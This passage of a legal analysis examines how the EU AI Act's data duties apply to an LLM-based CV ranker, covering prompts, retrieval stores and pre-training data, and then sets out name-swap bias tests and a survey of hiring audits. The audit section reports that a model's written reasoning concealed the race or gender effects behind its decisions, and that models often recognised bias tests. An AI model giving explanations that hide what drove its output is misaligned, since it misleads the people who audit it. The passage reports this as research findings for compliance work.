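However, the words "through fitting its learnable parameters" would be redundant if any data that steered the output counted as training data. Breaches of Article 10 can also lead to fines, which is a reason not to stretch the definition. Some of the article's standards are poorly suited to a handful of examples. If a group makes up 10% of applicants, five randomly chosen CVs will include nobody from that group with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. The duty to look for bias would still be useful, since Firm B could swap the examples and see which applicants' ranks changed.

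On balance, the examples are better classed as input data, because the model receives them with every request and its output depends on them. As the deployer of its own tool, Firm B would then have to choose relevant and sufficiently representative examples. But if it sold the tool with the five CVs built in, its customers would not control the CVs and so would have no duty for them under Article 26(4). Firm B would have no duty for them under Article 10 either, so no data duty would apply to the CVs, even though they influenced every shortlist.

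### The system prompt

The instructions in the template are harder to describe as data, because they are not records of anyone or anything. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* treats the governance of prompts and data separately, and uses "data" to mean only what trains or fine-tunes a model. It seems best to regard the template as part of the system's design, like the cut-off score in Firm A's software.

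Article 3(33) is about data that reaches the system, and the template is already inside Firm B's system. This answers the best counterargument, that the template is input because the model receives it with every request. If recruiters instead typed the same instructions from a memo into a vendor's assistant, the instructions would come from outside the system and would probably be input data. The employer, as deployer, would then have to ensure that they were "sufficiently representative", a requirement with no clear meaning for an instruction.

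With the template outside the data duties, Firm B would have to use risk management to deal with the sentence "prefer applicants with unbroken careers", which could do as much harm as thousands of biased labels. The template can still help show compliance with Article 10. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into 488 questions for the provider of a hiring tool that uses another company's model without further training. One question is about which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. The evidence they suggest includes the prompt templates and tests that remove a detail from a CV to see how the score changes.

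### The CVs used to choose a prompt

Firm B probably tried more than one template. Suppose it tested three on 200 old applications and kept the one whose shortlists best matched the recruiters' choices. Those applications are closest to validation data, because Firm B used them to evaluate a model that the model company had already trained and to choose a template, which, like a hyperparameter, is set by trial rather than by training.

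The 200 applications fit the label of validation data better than that of testing data, because testing has to be independent. Firm B chose the template that scored best on these applications, so that score probably overstates how well the template works, and Firm B needs other CVs for the test. Against the validation label, it can be argued that a paragraph of English is not a parameter and that Firm B has no learning process to tune.

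This could matter a great deal if Firm B's system counts as one developed without training. Article 10 would then cover the CVs used to test the final template, but not the 200 used to choose it. If all 200 came from applicants for head-office jobs, Firm B might choose a template that works badly for shop staff, and it would find out only if the test set included CVs from shop applicants. Punzi and colleagues apply their questions about design choices and data sources only to the testing data. Their questions about who labelled the CVs and whether they represent real use would be just as useful for the 200.

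Classifying the data is even harder when prompt writing is automated. A program can write hundreds of templates, score each on labelled CVs, vary the best ones and repeat. Because an algorithm is then using data to set the words of the prompt, those words resemble learnable parameters and the CVs resemble training data. Yet the result is ordinary text that an employee could have written, and Article 3 does not clearly define when trying out templates becomes training.

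### Documents that the system retrieves

Firm B's retrieval store holds job profiles, which describe the work and grade of each post, and past appraisals of its employees. The phrase "directly acquired by" in the definition of input data describes almost exactly how the system fetches these documents.

The main objection to classing retrieved documents as input data is that they can determine the system's output. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a retrieval store as "behaviorally, part of the system's effective training data". In its example, a company has a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness, and rebuilds the chatbot's document index three weeks after the conformity assessment. The chatbot's rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9%, although the model's weights are the same. But any input can affect how well a system performs, and elsewhere the paper treats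 retrieved passages as part of the "effective input".

An old type of classifier provides a better argument. Firm A could have stored its 14,000 labelled applications and scored each new CV by looking up the $k$ most similar ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ stored applications closest to the new CV $x$. If recruiters invited 20 of the 25 most similar applicants, $p$ is 0.8. This method, called k-nearest neighbours, fits no weights, yet textbooks call the stored applications training data. Under a literal reading of Article 3(29), such a classifier would have no training data. A court might find that hard to accept for such a common technique and read "fitting" more loosely.

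Firm B's appraisals would then be difficult to exclude. Suppose the system retrieves the appraisals of the employees most similar to each applicant and favours applicants when those employees received high marks. The marks work as labels. If managers marked down part-time staff, applicants who have worked part-time will rank lower.

This argument does not apply to the job profiles, which contain no marks. Even for the appraisals, it would oddly mean that an HR employee who files a new one is training the system. The whole store is therefore more likely to count as input data, though that label understates the role of the appraisals.

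Some texts suggest wider coverage. A summary above Article 10 on the European Commission's page extends the requirements to "all datasets used in high-risk AI systems", but the summary is not binding, and the article names only training, validation and testing data. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN for a draft European standard on data sets, gives the standard's scope as "any data". A company that followed such a standard might manage its retrieval store as carefully as a training set, but a standard cannot add a legal duty that Article 10 does not contain.

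If the store is input data, Article 26(4) requires Firm B to make the contents relevant and sufficiently representative, because Firm B fills the store and so controls it. Appraisals from one department would probably not be enough for a tool that ranks applicants for every department. But Article 26(4) does not require Firm B to correct mistakes in the appraisals or check them for bias.

If Firm B sold the tool to the supermarket chain with job profiles that only Firm B could edit, neither company would owe a data duty for the profiles. If the chain filled the store itself, the chain would owe the duty in Article 26(4). Firm B could add to that duty through its instructions for use, which deployers must follow. It could require the chain to check the appraisals for errors before adding them.

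Article 10 may still apply to the copy of the store used in testing. Firm B cannot test the ranker without documents for it to retrieve, so that copy is arguably part of the testing data. The live store may differ from it by the next day. Schnurr (2026) observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company may fine-tune a model only once, while the data for retrieval may change constantly. Paul and Nandy recommend recording a digital fingerprint of each version of the store and logging what the system retrieves for each request, so that someone can later reconstruct what the model received. Schnurr suggests that suppliers of data tell the provider about its content, quality checks and governance, even if they did not use it to train a model. Firm B could ask any company that sells it job profiles for this information.

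### Who owes what

As long as Firm B uses the tool only for its own hiring, it is both the provider and the deployer in this table.

| Artefact | Likely category | Data duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning set | Training data | Article 10(2) to (4) | Provider |
| Applications used to fit a soft prompt | Training data | Article 10(2) to (4) | Provider |
| Worked examples in the template | Input data | Article 26(4) | Deployer, if it controls the examples; otherwise nobody |
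| System prompt | Part of the system's design | None | Nobody |
| CVs used to compare prompts | Validation data | Article 10(2) to (4), unless the system counts as developed without training | Provider |
| CVs kept for the final test | Testing data | Article 10(2) to (4) | Provider |
| Job profiles and appraisals in the live store | Input data | Article 26(4) | Deployer, if it controls the store; otherwise nobody |
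| Copy of the store used in the final test | Arguably testing data | Article 10(2) to (4) | Provider |
| New applicants' CVs | Input data | Article 26(4) | Deployer, as far as it controls them |

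## Whether the data duties reach the pre-training corpus

That table omits the pre-training corpus of the model that Firm B rents. Most of what the model has learned about jobs, qualifications and careers comes from this corpus, which Firm B has never seen. If Article 10 covers the corpus, Firm B must vouch for trillions of words that another company collected. If not, Firm B's duties under Article 10 may cover only the few hundred CVs in its final test.

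### What Article 10 requires, and of which systems

The amended article, which the European Commission publishes with the changes of July 2026 marked, has five paragraphs, numbered 1 to 4 and 6.

- Paragraph 1 applies to high-risk systems "which make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data". The provider must develop them on the basis of training, validation and testing data sets that meet the standards in paragraphs 2 to 4, "whenever such data sets are used".
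- Paragraph 2 is about managing the data. Apart from origin, labelling and bias, the provider must consider its design choices, assess whether it has enough suitable data, and identify any gaps that prevent it from complying with the Act.
- Paragraph 3 contains the quality standards, such as relevance and representativeness, which depend on the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. A combination of data sets can meet these standards even if no single set does.
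- Paragraph 4 requires the data to reflect the particular place, context and behaviour in which the system will work, as far as the purpose requires.
- Paragraph 6 is for systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". For them, paragraphs 2 to 4 apply only to the testing data.

The Digital Omnibus moved the old paragraph 5, on sensitive personal data, to a new Article 4a and adjusted the cross-references, but it did not change the phrases that determine Firm B's position.

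Those phrases are easy to apply to Firm A, which trained its classifier and so owes the full set of duties for all 20,000 of its applications. They are also easy to apply to a tool that nobody trained, such as a set of 40 rules written by an HR manager, one of which rejects applicants for delivery jobs who have no driving licence. This tool has no training data, so its provider is responsible only for the CVs used to test it. Paragraph 6 was probably written for such tools. Recital 12, which the European Commission quotes in its FAQ, divides AI techniques into machine learning, which learns from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which work from rules and facts that experts have encoded.

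Firm B's ranker fits neither case, because it contains a trained model that Firm B did not train. Article 10 does not specify who must have done the training, when, or for what purpose. The phrase "whenever such data sets are used" could refer to use by anyone who contributed to the system or only to use by its provider.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note the same ambiguity in the term "training data" in *Regulating AI Agents*. It could mean only the data a system's provider uses to fine-tune a model, or it could also include the data used to train the model originally. For Firm B, Article 10 therefore has three possible readings. On the broad reading, the pre-training corpus must meet the standards. On the narrow reading, only the test CVs must. On the shared reading, each company is responsible for the data it controls, and Firm B must obtain information about the rest.

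No official guidance settles the matter. The European Commission planned to develop guidance during 2026 on meeting the high-risk requirements, but its latest document, from 16 November, concerns a different duty. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* presents a questionnaire for certain deployers, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and insurance tools. A private employer like Firm B does not have to fill it in. Uuk's round-up a week later covers the questionnaire but no guidelines on Article 10. The technical standard on data is also unfinished, and the duties do not yet apply, so courts have had no occasion to interpret them.

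### The broad reading: the corpus must meet the standards

The case for including the corpus has four steps.

1. Firm B's ranker contains a model with parameters $\theta$. Under recital 97, models are "essential components of AI systems" and typically form part of them.
2. The model company set those parameters by training. The ranker therefore makes use of a technique involving training, and paragraph 1 applies whoever did the training.
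3. The corpus served to fit the parameters, so it is training data under Article 3(29).
4. Firm B is the provider, so it must ensure that the corpus meets paragraphs 2 to 4.

It is hard to deny that the ranker makes use of training, because its behaviour comes from data, unlike that of the tool with 40 written rules. The broad reading also fits the product safety law on which the Act is based, which makes a lift manufacturer responsible for the cables it buys.

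It is more doubtful that the corpus counts as training data. Article 3(29) refers to training "an AI system", and Firm B's system did not exist when the model company trained the model. Someone who favours the classification could reply that the fitted parameters are now part of the system, and that it does not matter when they were fitted. Even if that is right, it is hard to see how anyone could apply paragraphs 3 and 4 to the corpus.

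The corpus would have to be representative for a purpose that nobody had when the model company collected it. At Firm A, every training record describes an applicant. If 12% of applicants are over 55 but only 4% of the records come from that age group, the firm can see the shortfall and look for more records. A corpus of web pages, books and computer code has no such records to count. Suppose Firm B hires in Germany and learns that 4 billion of the corpus's 2 trillion tokens, or 0.2%, are in German. Firm B could not tell whether this is enough, or what it would mean for those tokens to represent older applicants. It is also unclear what would count as an error. A false statement in a novel is not a mistake in the way that a wrong label is, and misspelt text may help a model to read CVs that contain misspellings.

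The same general-purpose model might be part of a CV ranker in Germany, an exam marker in Portugal and a loan tool in Finland. If the data duties covered its pre-training corpus, the corpus would have to be representative for each of these systems, and the same corpus could comply in one and fail in another.

Paragraph 3 allows a combination of data sets to meet the standards, which might seem to help. Firm B could fine-tune the model on 20,000 German applications of 1,000 tokens each. That would add 20 million tokens to 2 trillion, or

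$$\frac{2 \times 10^{7}}{2 \times 10^{12}} = 0.001\%$$

of the total. Measured by volume, the combination is no more representative than the corpus alone. It would be fairer to measure the influence of each set on the shortlist, since fine-tuning has an effect far out of proportion to its size, but Article 10 gives no method for that. If Firm B only prompts the model, it has no training data of its own to add.

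It is also unclear how a provider could remedy a breach. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) examine whether unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the influence of particular data, could help companies comply with the Act. They leave out Article 10. They think a provider has to meet it at the level of the data set, so unlearning cannot cure a violation, though they would like lawmakers or courts to confirm this. They also leave open whether a provider that repairs its data must remove the effect of the old data from models already trained on it.

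That second question is easy to answer for Firm A, which can correct the labels and retrain the classifier. Firm B cannot correct the corpus. If Marino and colleagues are right and the broad reading is also correct, Firm B could prove that its ranker treats every group of applicants equally well and still be in breach because of the corpus.

Taken literally, the broad reading would stop almost anyone from lawfully building a high-risk system on a general-purpose model. Article 25(1)(c), which makes companies like Firm B providers, would be a strange rule if no such provider could comply. The drafting history also counts against the broad reading. Parliament wanted a data-governance duty for the makers of foundation models, but the final Act left it out. The broad reading would restore most of that duty but impose it on the makers' customers, who have the least control over the data.

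The Commission's non-binding summary of Article 10 refers to "all datasets", which is weak support for including the pre-training corpus. The summary adds "even those not involving model training". If "those" refers to systems, the summary omits the limit in paragraph 6.

### The narrow reading: only the test CVs must meet the standards

The narrow reading starts from the opening words of paragraph 6, "For the development of high-risk AI systems". Article 10 regulates how a provider develops a system. Firm B began developing its ranker when it wrote the first template, and it trained nothing between then and launch. Paragraph 6 therefore applies, and paragraphs 2 to 4 cover only the CVs in the final test.

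Punzi and colleagues adopt this reading in their questions for providers of hiring tools, where they rewrite every item in paragraphs 2 to 4 as a duty for testing data. They present the checklist as already limited to the obligations relevant to a tool built without fine-tuning, without arguing for this reading. They arrived at it while working with a bank's compliance team, and other companies may well read the duties the same narrow way.

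Testing data can reveal a good deal about a model whose corpus nobody can inspect. Punzi and colleagues ask, among other things, whether the tests are good enough to detect biases from upstream data and whether the sample is large enough for reliable results within each group. In a test set of 500 CVs, a group that makes up 4% of applicants would have only about 20. The general duties on risk management and accuracy also apply, so a firm with few duties under Article 10 still can't ignore what the model learned from its corpus.

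The difficulty is that the data duties become lighter as a provider relies more on a model someone else trained. Firm A must govern 20,000 applications, whereas Firm B must govern only the 500 in its test if it just prompts the model. Suppose Firm B finds that the ranker undervalues vocational qualifications and fine-tunes the model on 2,000 carefully chosen applications. Paragraph 6 no longer applies, because Firm B has now trained a model. It must govern those 2,000 applications, the 200 it used to choose its template and the 500 in the test, or 2,700 in all. Firm B must therefore govern more than five times as many applications because it adapted the tool to its own applicants, while the pre-training corpus remains outside Article 10.

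Punzi and colleagues partly address this incentive. In their checklist, they ask a provider that chose a language model without fine-tuning whether it also considered a design that involves training, and whether it can justify its choice. They base this on paragraph 2(e), which covers the availability and suitability of data. A provider that follows the checklist would at least have to record why it chose the option with fewer data duties. But if paragraph 2 covers only testing data, as the rest of the checklist assumes, it is doubtful that the law requires such a record.

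The narrow reading has a more serious weakness, which appears if Firm A sells its trained classifier, as a bare file of weights, to a staffing agency. The agency adds a login page and a screen for recruiters, and launches the product under its own name. The agency has trained nothing, so on the narrow reading it owes duties only for its test data. Firm A has supplied a model rather than a system, so it may not be a provider under the high-risk rules. Chapter V does not apply either, because a model that can only sort CVs is not general-purpose. The 14,000 labelled applications used to train the classifier would then fall outside Article 10, even though lawmakers wrote it for just this kind of data.

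One way to avoid this result is to ask what the training was for, instead of who did it. Firm A trained its classifier to select job applicants, so the agency's product would count as using training. The model company trained its model for no particular use, so Firm B's ranker would not. Article 17(1)(f), on the provider's quality management system, offers some support for this approach. It covers operations on data performed "before and for the purpose of" putting high-risk systems on the market or into service. Gardhouse and colleagues take this wording as a sign that the data duties mostly end at launch, but "for the purpose of" also suggests a link between the data work and a high-risk system, which Firm A's labels have and a general corpus lacks.

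This version of the narrow reading gives sensible results in both cases. But paragraph 6 contains nothing about purpose, so a court would have to supply that condition. The reading would also leave a hard borderline case. After pre-training, a model company might train its model on thousands of tasks, including examples of ranked CVs, and then advertise it to recruiters. Those examples would arguably be training data for a high-risk purpose, even though they make up a tiny part of what the model learned and Firm B might not know they exist.

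### The shared reading: each company answers for its own data

On the shared reading, Firm B's ranker uses training, so Firm B cannot rely on paragraph 6, but "whenever such data sets are used" means use by the provider. Firm B must therefore apply paragraphs 2 to 4 to the 200 CVs it used to compare templates and to the CVs in its final test. The model company used the corpus, and its duties are in Chapter V. Those duties include giving information to companies that build on the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the information must allow these companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to "fulfil their own obligations under the AI Act".

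Paul and Nandy turn this division into an automated checking procedure. They say an earlier version of their work misread the Act as requiring documentation of every item in a foundation model's training data. In their current version, a company building on such a model has different duties for each layer of data. For the pre-training corpus, the company checks that the model's provider has published the training data summary required by Article 53 and that the summary is machine-readable. For fine-tuning data, it records the source of each item, who labelled it and which quality filters it passed. For a retrieval store, it tracks versions.

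A company could do all this in practice, which is the main attraction of the shared reading. It also gives each task to the company best placed to do it. But the legal basis is weak. Paul and Nandy rely on Articles 25 and 53, which govern responsibility along the supply chain and the model company's own duties. Neither provides that a published summary satisfies Article 10. Their check would also pass a badly biased corpus as long as its summary was in the right format.

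The word "control" does not appear in Article 10 either. Lawmakers did make control a condition for deployers in Article 26(4), so its absence from Article 10 suggests that they did not intend the provider's duty to depend on it. A control test would also add some duties while removing others. Paul and Nandy include the retrieval store because the company controls it, but the store is probably input data and therefore outside Article 10.

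It is also unclear whether "whenever such data sets are used" means use by the provider. The phrase may be there only because some ways of training a model need no separate validation set, and without it Article 10 might seem to require one.

The duty to share information cannot fill the gap by itself, because the argument becomes circular. The model company must give Firm B the information Firm B needs to meet its obligations. That includes information about the corpus only if Firm B has an obligation concerning the corpus. On the shared reading, that obligation is to obtain what the model company must tell it.

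Gardhouse and colleagues propose avoiding the circularity by starting from data protection law. Their argument concerns personal data in the corpus, such as names and career histories on public web pages.

1. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considered models that retain personal data from their training. A company that deploys such a model may have to assess whether the training was lawful, including where the data came from.
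2. Where data protection law requires an impact assessment, Article 26(9) of the AI Act makes the deployer use the information supplied by the system's provider.
3. The provider can supply this information only if it obtains it from the model company.
4. Paragraph 2(b) of Article 10, on the origin of data and the original purpose of collecting personal data, can therefore be read as including personal data used to train the model. This would in turn require the model company to disclose the information.

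The need for information is real, but it does not strictly follow that Article 10 covers the corpus. A provider could pass on what it learns about the corpus even if Article 10 did not apply to it. Gardhouse and colleagues claim only that paragraph 2(b) "can be read" this way. Their argument is also limited to personal data and to one item in paragraph 2. It gives no reason to require the corpus to be representative of job applicants.

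That limit is useful because it separates two kinds of duty. Paragraph 2 requires management practices "appropriate for the intended purpose", and asking a supplier where its data came from could be an appropriate practice. Under paragraph 2(h), Firm B could record what it could not find out and how it made up for this in testing. Paragraphs 3 and 4, by contrast, set standards for the data themselves, and having information about an unrepresentative corpus does not make it representative. The shared reading is therefore most plausible if paragraph 2 applies to the corpus in this light form and paragraphs 3 and 4 do not apply to it. However, paragraph 1 refers to all three together, which makes them harder to separate.

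It is also uncertain how much Firm B would learn. Gardhouse and colleagues believe that information on the data's origin and purpose probably exists, because model companies already have to document it for the authorities. But some provisions on what customers receive require only a high-level description. Firm B might learn that the corpus contains "publicly available web data", filtered for quality, but not whether that includes CVs.

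### Firm B under each reading

The readings lead to different duties for four sets of data, the last of which exists only if Firm B decides to fine-tune.

| Data set | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Shared reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training corpus | Paragraphs 2 to 4 | No duty | Obtain and assess the model company's information |
| 200 applications used to choose a template | Paragraphs 2 to 4 | No duty, unless Firm B also fine-tunes | Paragraphs 2 to 4 |
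| CVs in the final test | Paragraphs 2 to 4 | Paragraphs 2 to 4 | Paragraphs 2 to 4 |
| Fine-tuning set, if any | Paragraphs 2 to 4 | Paragraphs 2 to 4 | Paragraphs 2 to 4 |

On the broad reading, Firm B could not launch the ranker. If it rented a model whose developer publishes the corpus, it could inspect the data, but the text would still come from the web rather than from people applying for its jobs. Firm B would have to train its own classifier, like Firm A, and would need past hiring decisions that it may not have.

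On the narrow reading, Firm B could launch after checking its test set, and Article 10 would not require it to ask the model company anything.

On the shared reading, Firm B would correct the 200 applications as well, and would ask the model company how much of the corpus is in German, whether it includes CVs or job adverts, and whether the company filtered out personal data. Suppose the company says that 0.2% of the corpus is in German and declines to answer the other questions. Firm B would record the gaps and could add German CVs with unusual layouts and older qualifications to its test, since a model trained mostly on English text might do badly on those. The information would help Firm B decide what to test, but it would not prove anything about the ranker.

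The narrow reading, with the condition about purpose, probably fits Article 10 best. It respects the limit in paragraph 6, keeps labelled hiring data within the rules when one company sells a classifier to another, and does not require anyone using a rented model to do the impossible. Even so, Firm B would be wise to do what the shared reading requires. Checking 200 more applications and writing to a supplier costs little, while Paul and Nandy put the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. If a supervisor took the broad reading, these precautions would not be enough, and Firm B could comply only by giving up the rented model.

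## Checking for bias without seeing the training data

Whatever Article 10 covers, Firm B still has to find out, without seeing the pre-training corpus, whether its ranker treats some applicants unfairly. By contrast, paragraph 2(f) of the article requires a provider to examine its data sets for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Paragraph 2(g) requires measures against those biases, and paragraph 2(h) requires a plan for any gaps in the data.

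### The assumption that bias comes from a data set

Firm A can follow these steps almost literally. Suppose it finds that recruiters invited 20% of the applicants without a career break, but only 10% of equally experienced applicants with one. Most people with a break are women, so this could be sex discrimination. Firm A then asks a panel to review the rejections, corrects the labels that the panel cannot justify, retrains the classifier and checks whether the gap has closed.

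Paragraph 2(f) also stresses cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. That would happen if Firm A retrained every year on decisions recruiters made with the classifier's advice, because one year's bias would end up in the next year's labels.

The procedure assumes that bias enters a system through a data set the provider can inspect, and that repairing the data set repairs the system, but neither is true of Firm B. Its ranker's preference for careers without gaps could come from the corpus, the model company's later training, a sentence in the template or a retrieved appraisal. The only data that Article 10 certainly covers at Firm B are the CVs in its final test, and correcting those does not change the ranker. If biased recruiters labelled the test CVs, for example, better labels would only make the test more accurate.

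### A data check that nobody could run

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates the Act into tests that a program can run on large language models, including a check of their training data. The check would score every sentence for toxicity, rate how positive the words around terms such as "female" or "Christian" are, and calculate how unequal those ratings are across groups. The researchers evaluated 12 models, nine of which had weights that anyone could download. They could not run this check on any of the 12 because they had no access to the training data.

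As a demonstration, the team ran the check on 2,000 random samples from the Pile, a public collection of text used to train several open models. The average toxicity was 0.013 and the inequality score was 0.455. These figures describe the Pile, so they are not evidence about any of the 12 models. Two other tests, which checked whether models reproduce copyrighted books or people's email addresses, did use parts of the Pile in place of the missing training data.

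Access to the corpus might not have helped Firm B much. An employer probably could not predict from an inequality score of 0.455 which applicants a ranker will put last, and Guldimann and colleagues themselves warn that examining data in isolation often fails to uncover unfair effects.

*COMPL-AI*, the test suite from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, tests only a model's outputs for bias. Its current version lists no check of training data, although an update is under way. One of its tests, BBQ, measures how often a model gives a prejudiced answer to an ambiguous question. Another, FaiRLLM, measures how closely a model's recommendations agree for users with different personal characteristics. Neither test involves CVs. In 2024 GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98 out of 1 on BBQ and 0.13 on FaiRLLM, so a good score on one general test is weak evidence of how a model will do on a different task.

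Firm B also cannot reconstruct the training data from the summaries that model companies must publish. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that most companies name Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that grows over time, without saying which version they used. An outsider therefore cannot look up which pages the model learned from.

### A name-swap test, step by step

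Firm B can still test the ranker by giving it two copies of a CV that differ only in the name and comparing the outcomes. Economists have long sent matched applications like these to employers. The method works as well on a model as on a recruiter, because it needs only their decisions.

Suppose Firm B hires in Germany and prepares 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, which is German on one copy and Turkish on the other. Its ranker compares applicants with each other, so Firm B runs each CV in a batch of other people's CVs, then changes only the name on that CV and runs the batch again. It records whether the CV made the shortlist each time.

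| | Turkish name shortlisted | Turkish name not shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| **German name shortlisted** | 170 | 60 |
| **German name not shortlisted** | 30 | 740 |

In 90 pairs, only one of the two CVs made the shortlist. CVs with German names made it 230 times (23%), and the same CVs with Turkish names made it 200 times (20%).

McNemar's test assesses whether chance could explain such a gap. It ignores the 910 pairs in which the name made no difference. If names had no systematic effect, each of the other 90 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the split should be close to 45 and 45. With $b$ pairs favouring one group and $c$ favouring the other, the statistic is

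$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = 10$$

Chance alone would produce a value this high only about twice in a thousand tests ($p \approx 0.002$). A more cautious version of the formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, gives 9.3, and $p$ is still about 0.002. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from just over one point to just under five. With 100 pairs and a split of 6 to 3, the gap would also be three points, but the statistic would be only 1, and chance could easily explain the gap.

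Firm B can conclude that the name affected the shortlist, at least with this template, this model version and these CVs, but not that names decided all 90 cases. The model samples its output, so some results would change between two runs with the same name. Firm B can measure how many by running unchanged batches twice. These random changes would fall about equally on both sides, though, so they do not explain the 60 to 30 split. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If Firm B made its 1,000 pairs from only 100 CVs, one odd CV could count ten times, and $p$ would come out too low.

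The test does not show where the preference came from. It also cannot establish whether three points is too much, since Article 10 gives no figure. Even a gap of zero would not show that the ranker is unbiased. If the ranker undervalues vocational qualifications, and applicants of Turkish origin hold them more often than others, it puts those applicants at a disadvantage. The test would miss this because both copies of a CV list the same qualification and are marked down equally.

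### What hiring audits have found

Researchers have run many such tests on language models. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan found a preference for White-associated names in embedding models, which software uses to measure how closely a CV matches a job advert. Later audits have found gaps in both directions, and sometimes none.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 matched pairs of applicants, built around real American job adverts, and asked whether to call each applicant for a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points (953 pairs to 443). Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many models. Gao and colleagues suggest the direction of the bias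 changed because companies changed the training that follows pre-training. If they are right, someone who had examined only the pre-training data would probably have predicted a bias in the wrong direction.

Measured bias also depends on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested leading commercial models of the time and four open ones, always with an instruction not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the gaps between demographic groups were close to zero. Adding details from a company's careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants. For Mistral Small, one of the open models, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in one setting, but adding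 the top-10% instruction brought it back.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Firm B's recruiters would learn little about bias from the reasons printed beside each name on the shortlist.

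Removing names from CVs does not solve the problem. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 100 CVs written without names for jobs in Singapore, and on 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. In head-to-head comparisons with the plain CV, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by an average of 6.5 points. CVs that suggested a Chinese man usually did best, while those that suggested Indian or Malay applicants tended to do worst. One model could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from these details, but hardly at all once the researchers removed the languages.

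A difference between matched inputs can also have more than one cause. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average for male versions, depending on the model and its assigned role. But the male versions also used words like "decisive" where the female ones used words like "empathetic". The researchers then separated these causes. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives and similar wording explained the rest.

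Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less bias. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points. Their prompts were minimal and contained none of the company details that had brought out the gaps Karvonen and Marks found in 2025, so the two results do not contradict each other.

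Vohra and Ravikiran also found that when four candidates differed only in their names, the models always ranked them as equal and, when asked what the request was for, usually answered that it was a bias test. Firm B would learn nothing, then, from putting both copies of a CV in the same batch. The models also gave the first candidate on the list an advantage of 0.11 places, at least as large as any effect of race or gender in the rankings. If Firm B's software lists applicants alphabetically, this advantage could hurt any group whose surnames tend to come late in the alphabet. A name-swap test that keeps each CV in the same position would miss this, and so would an examination of the training data.

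Firm B cannot rely on someone else's audit alone. It needs to test the prompt, documents and batch size that its recruiters will use. It also has to choose its own names, since four of these audits use American ethnic categories and the fifth uses Singaporean ones.

### Correcting a bias without repairing the data

Paragraph 2(g) calls for Firm B to address any gap it finds. Telling the model not to discriminate is easy but, on Karvonen and Marks's evidence, unreliable. Firm B could remove languages and hobbies as well as names, but some jobs require language skills. It could also switch to another model and test again.

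Karvonen and Marks propose changing what happens inside the model while it runs. They first record its internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads, on texts about people of different races or genders. The difference between the two groups' averages gives a direction $u$. Whenever the model later computes an activation $v$, a program replaces it with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u$$

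where $u$ has length 1 and $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Every applicant then has the same value on that one scale. In the open models, this reduced all gaps to below 2.5 points, at a cost of 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. No one had to find or repair the data behind the bias. But the method needs access to the model's internals, so Firm B could use it only if it ran an open model itself instead of renting one through a programming interface.

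### Sensitive data under Article 4a

A name-swap test needs no information about anyone's ethnicity, because Firm B chooses the names. To find the problem with vocational qualifications, Firm B would have to compare how real applicants from different groups fare, so it would need to know each applicant's group. Data protection law tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age.

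Article 10(5) used to make an exception for providers of high-risk systems that were looking for bias. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with a new article, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*. Paragraph 1 keeps the exception for those providers, but only where using the data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias under Article 10(2)(f) and (g). It sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
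- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- It strictly controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

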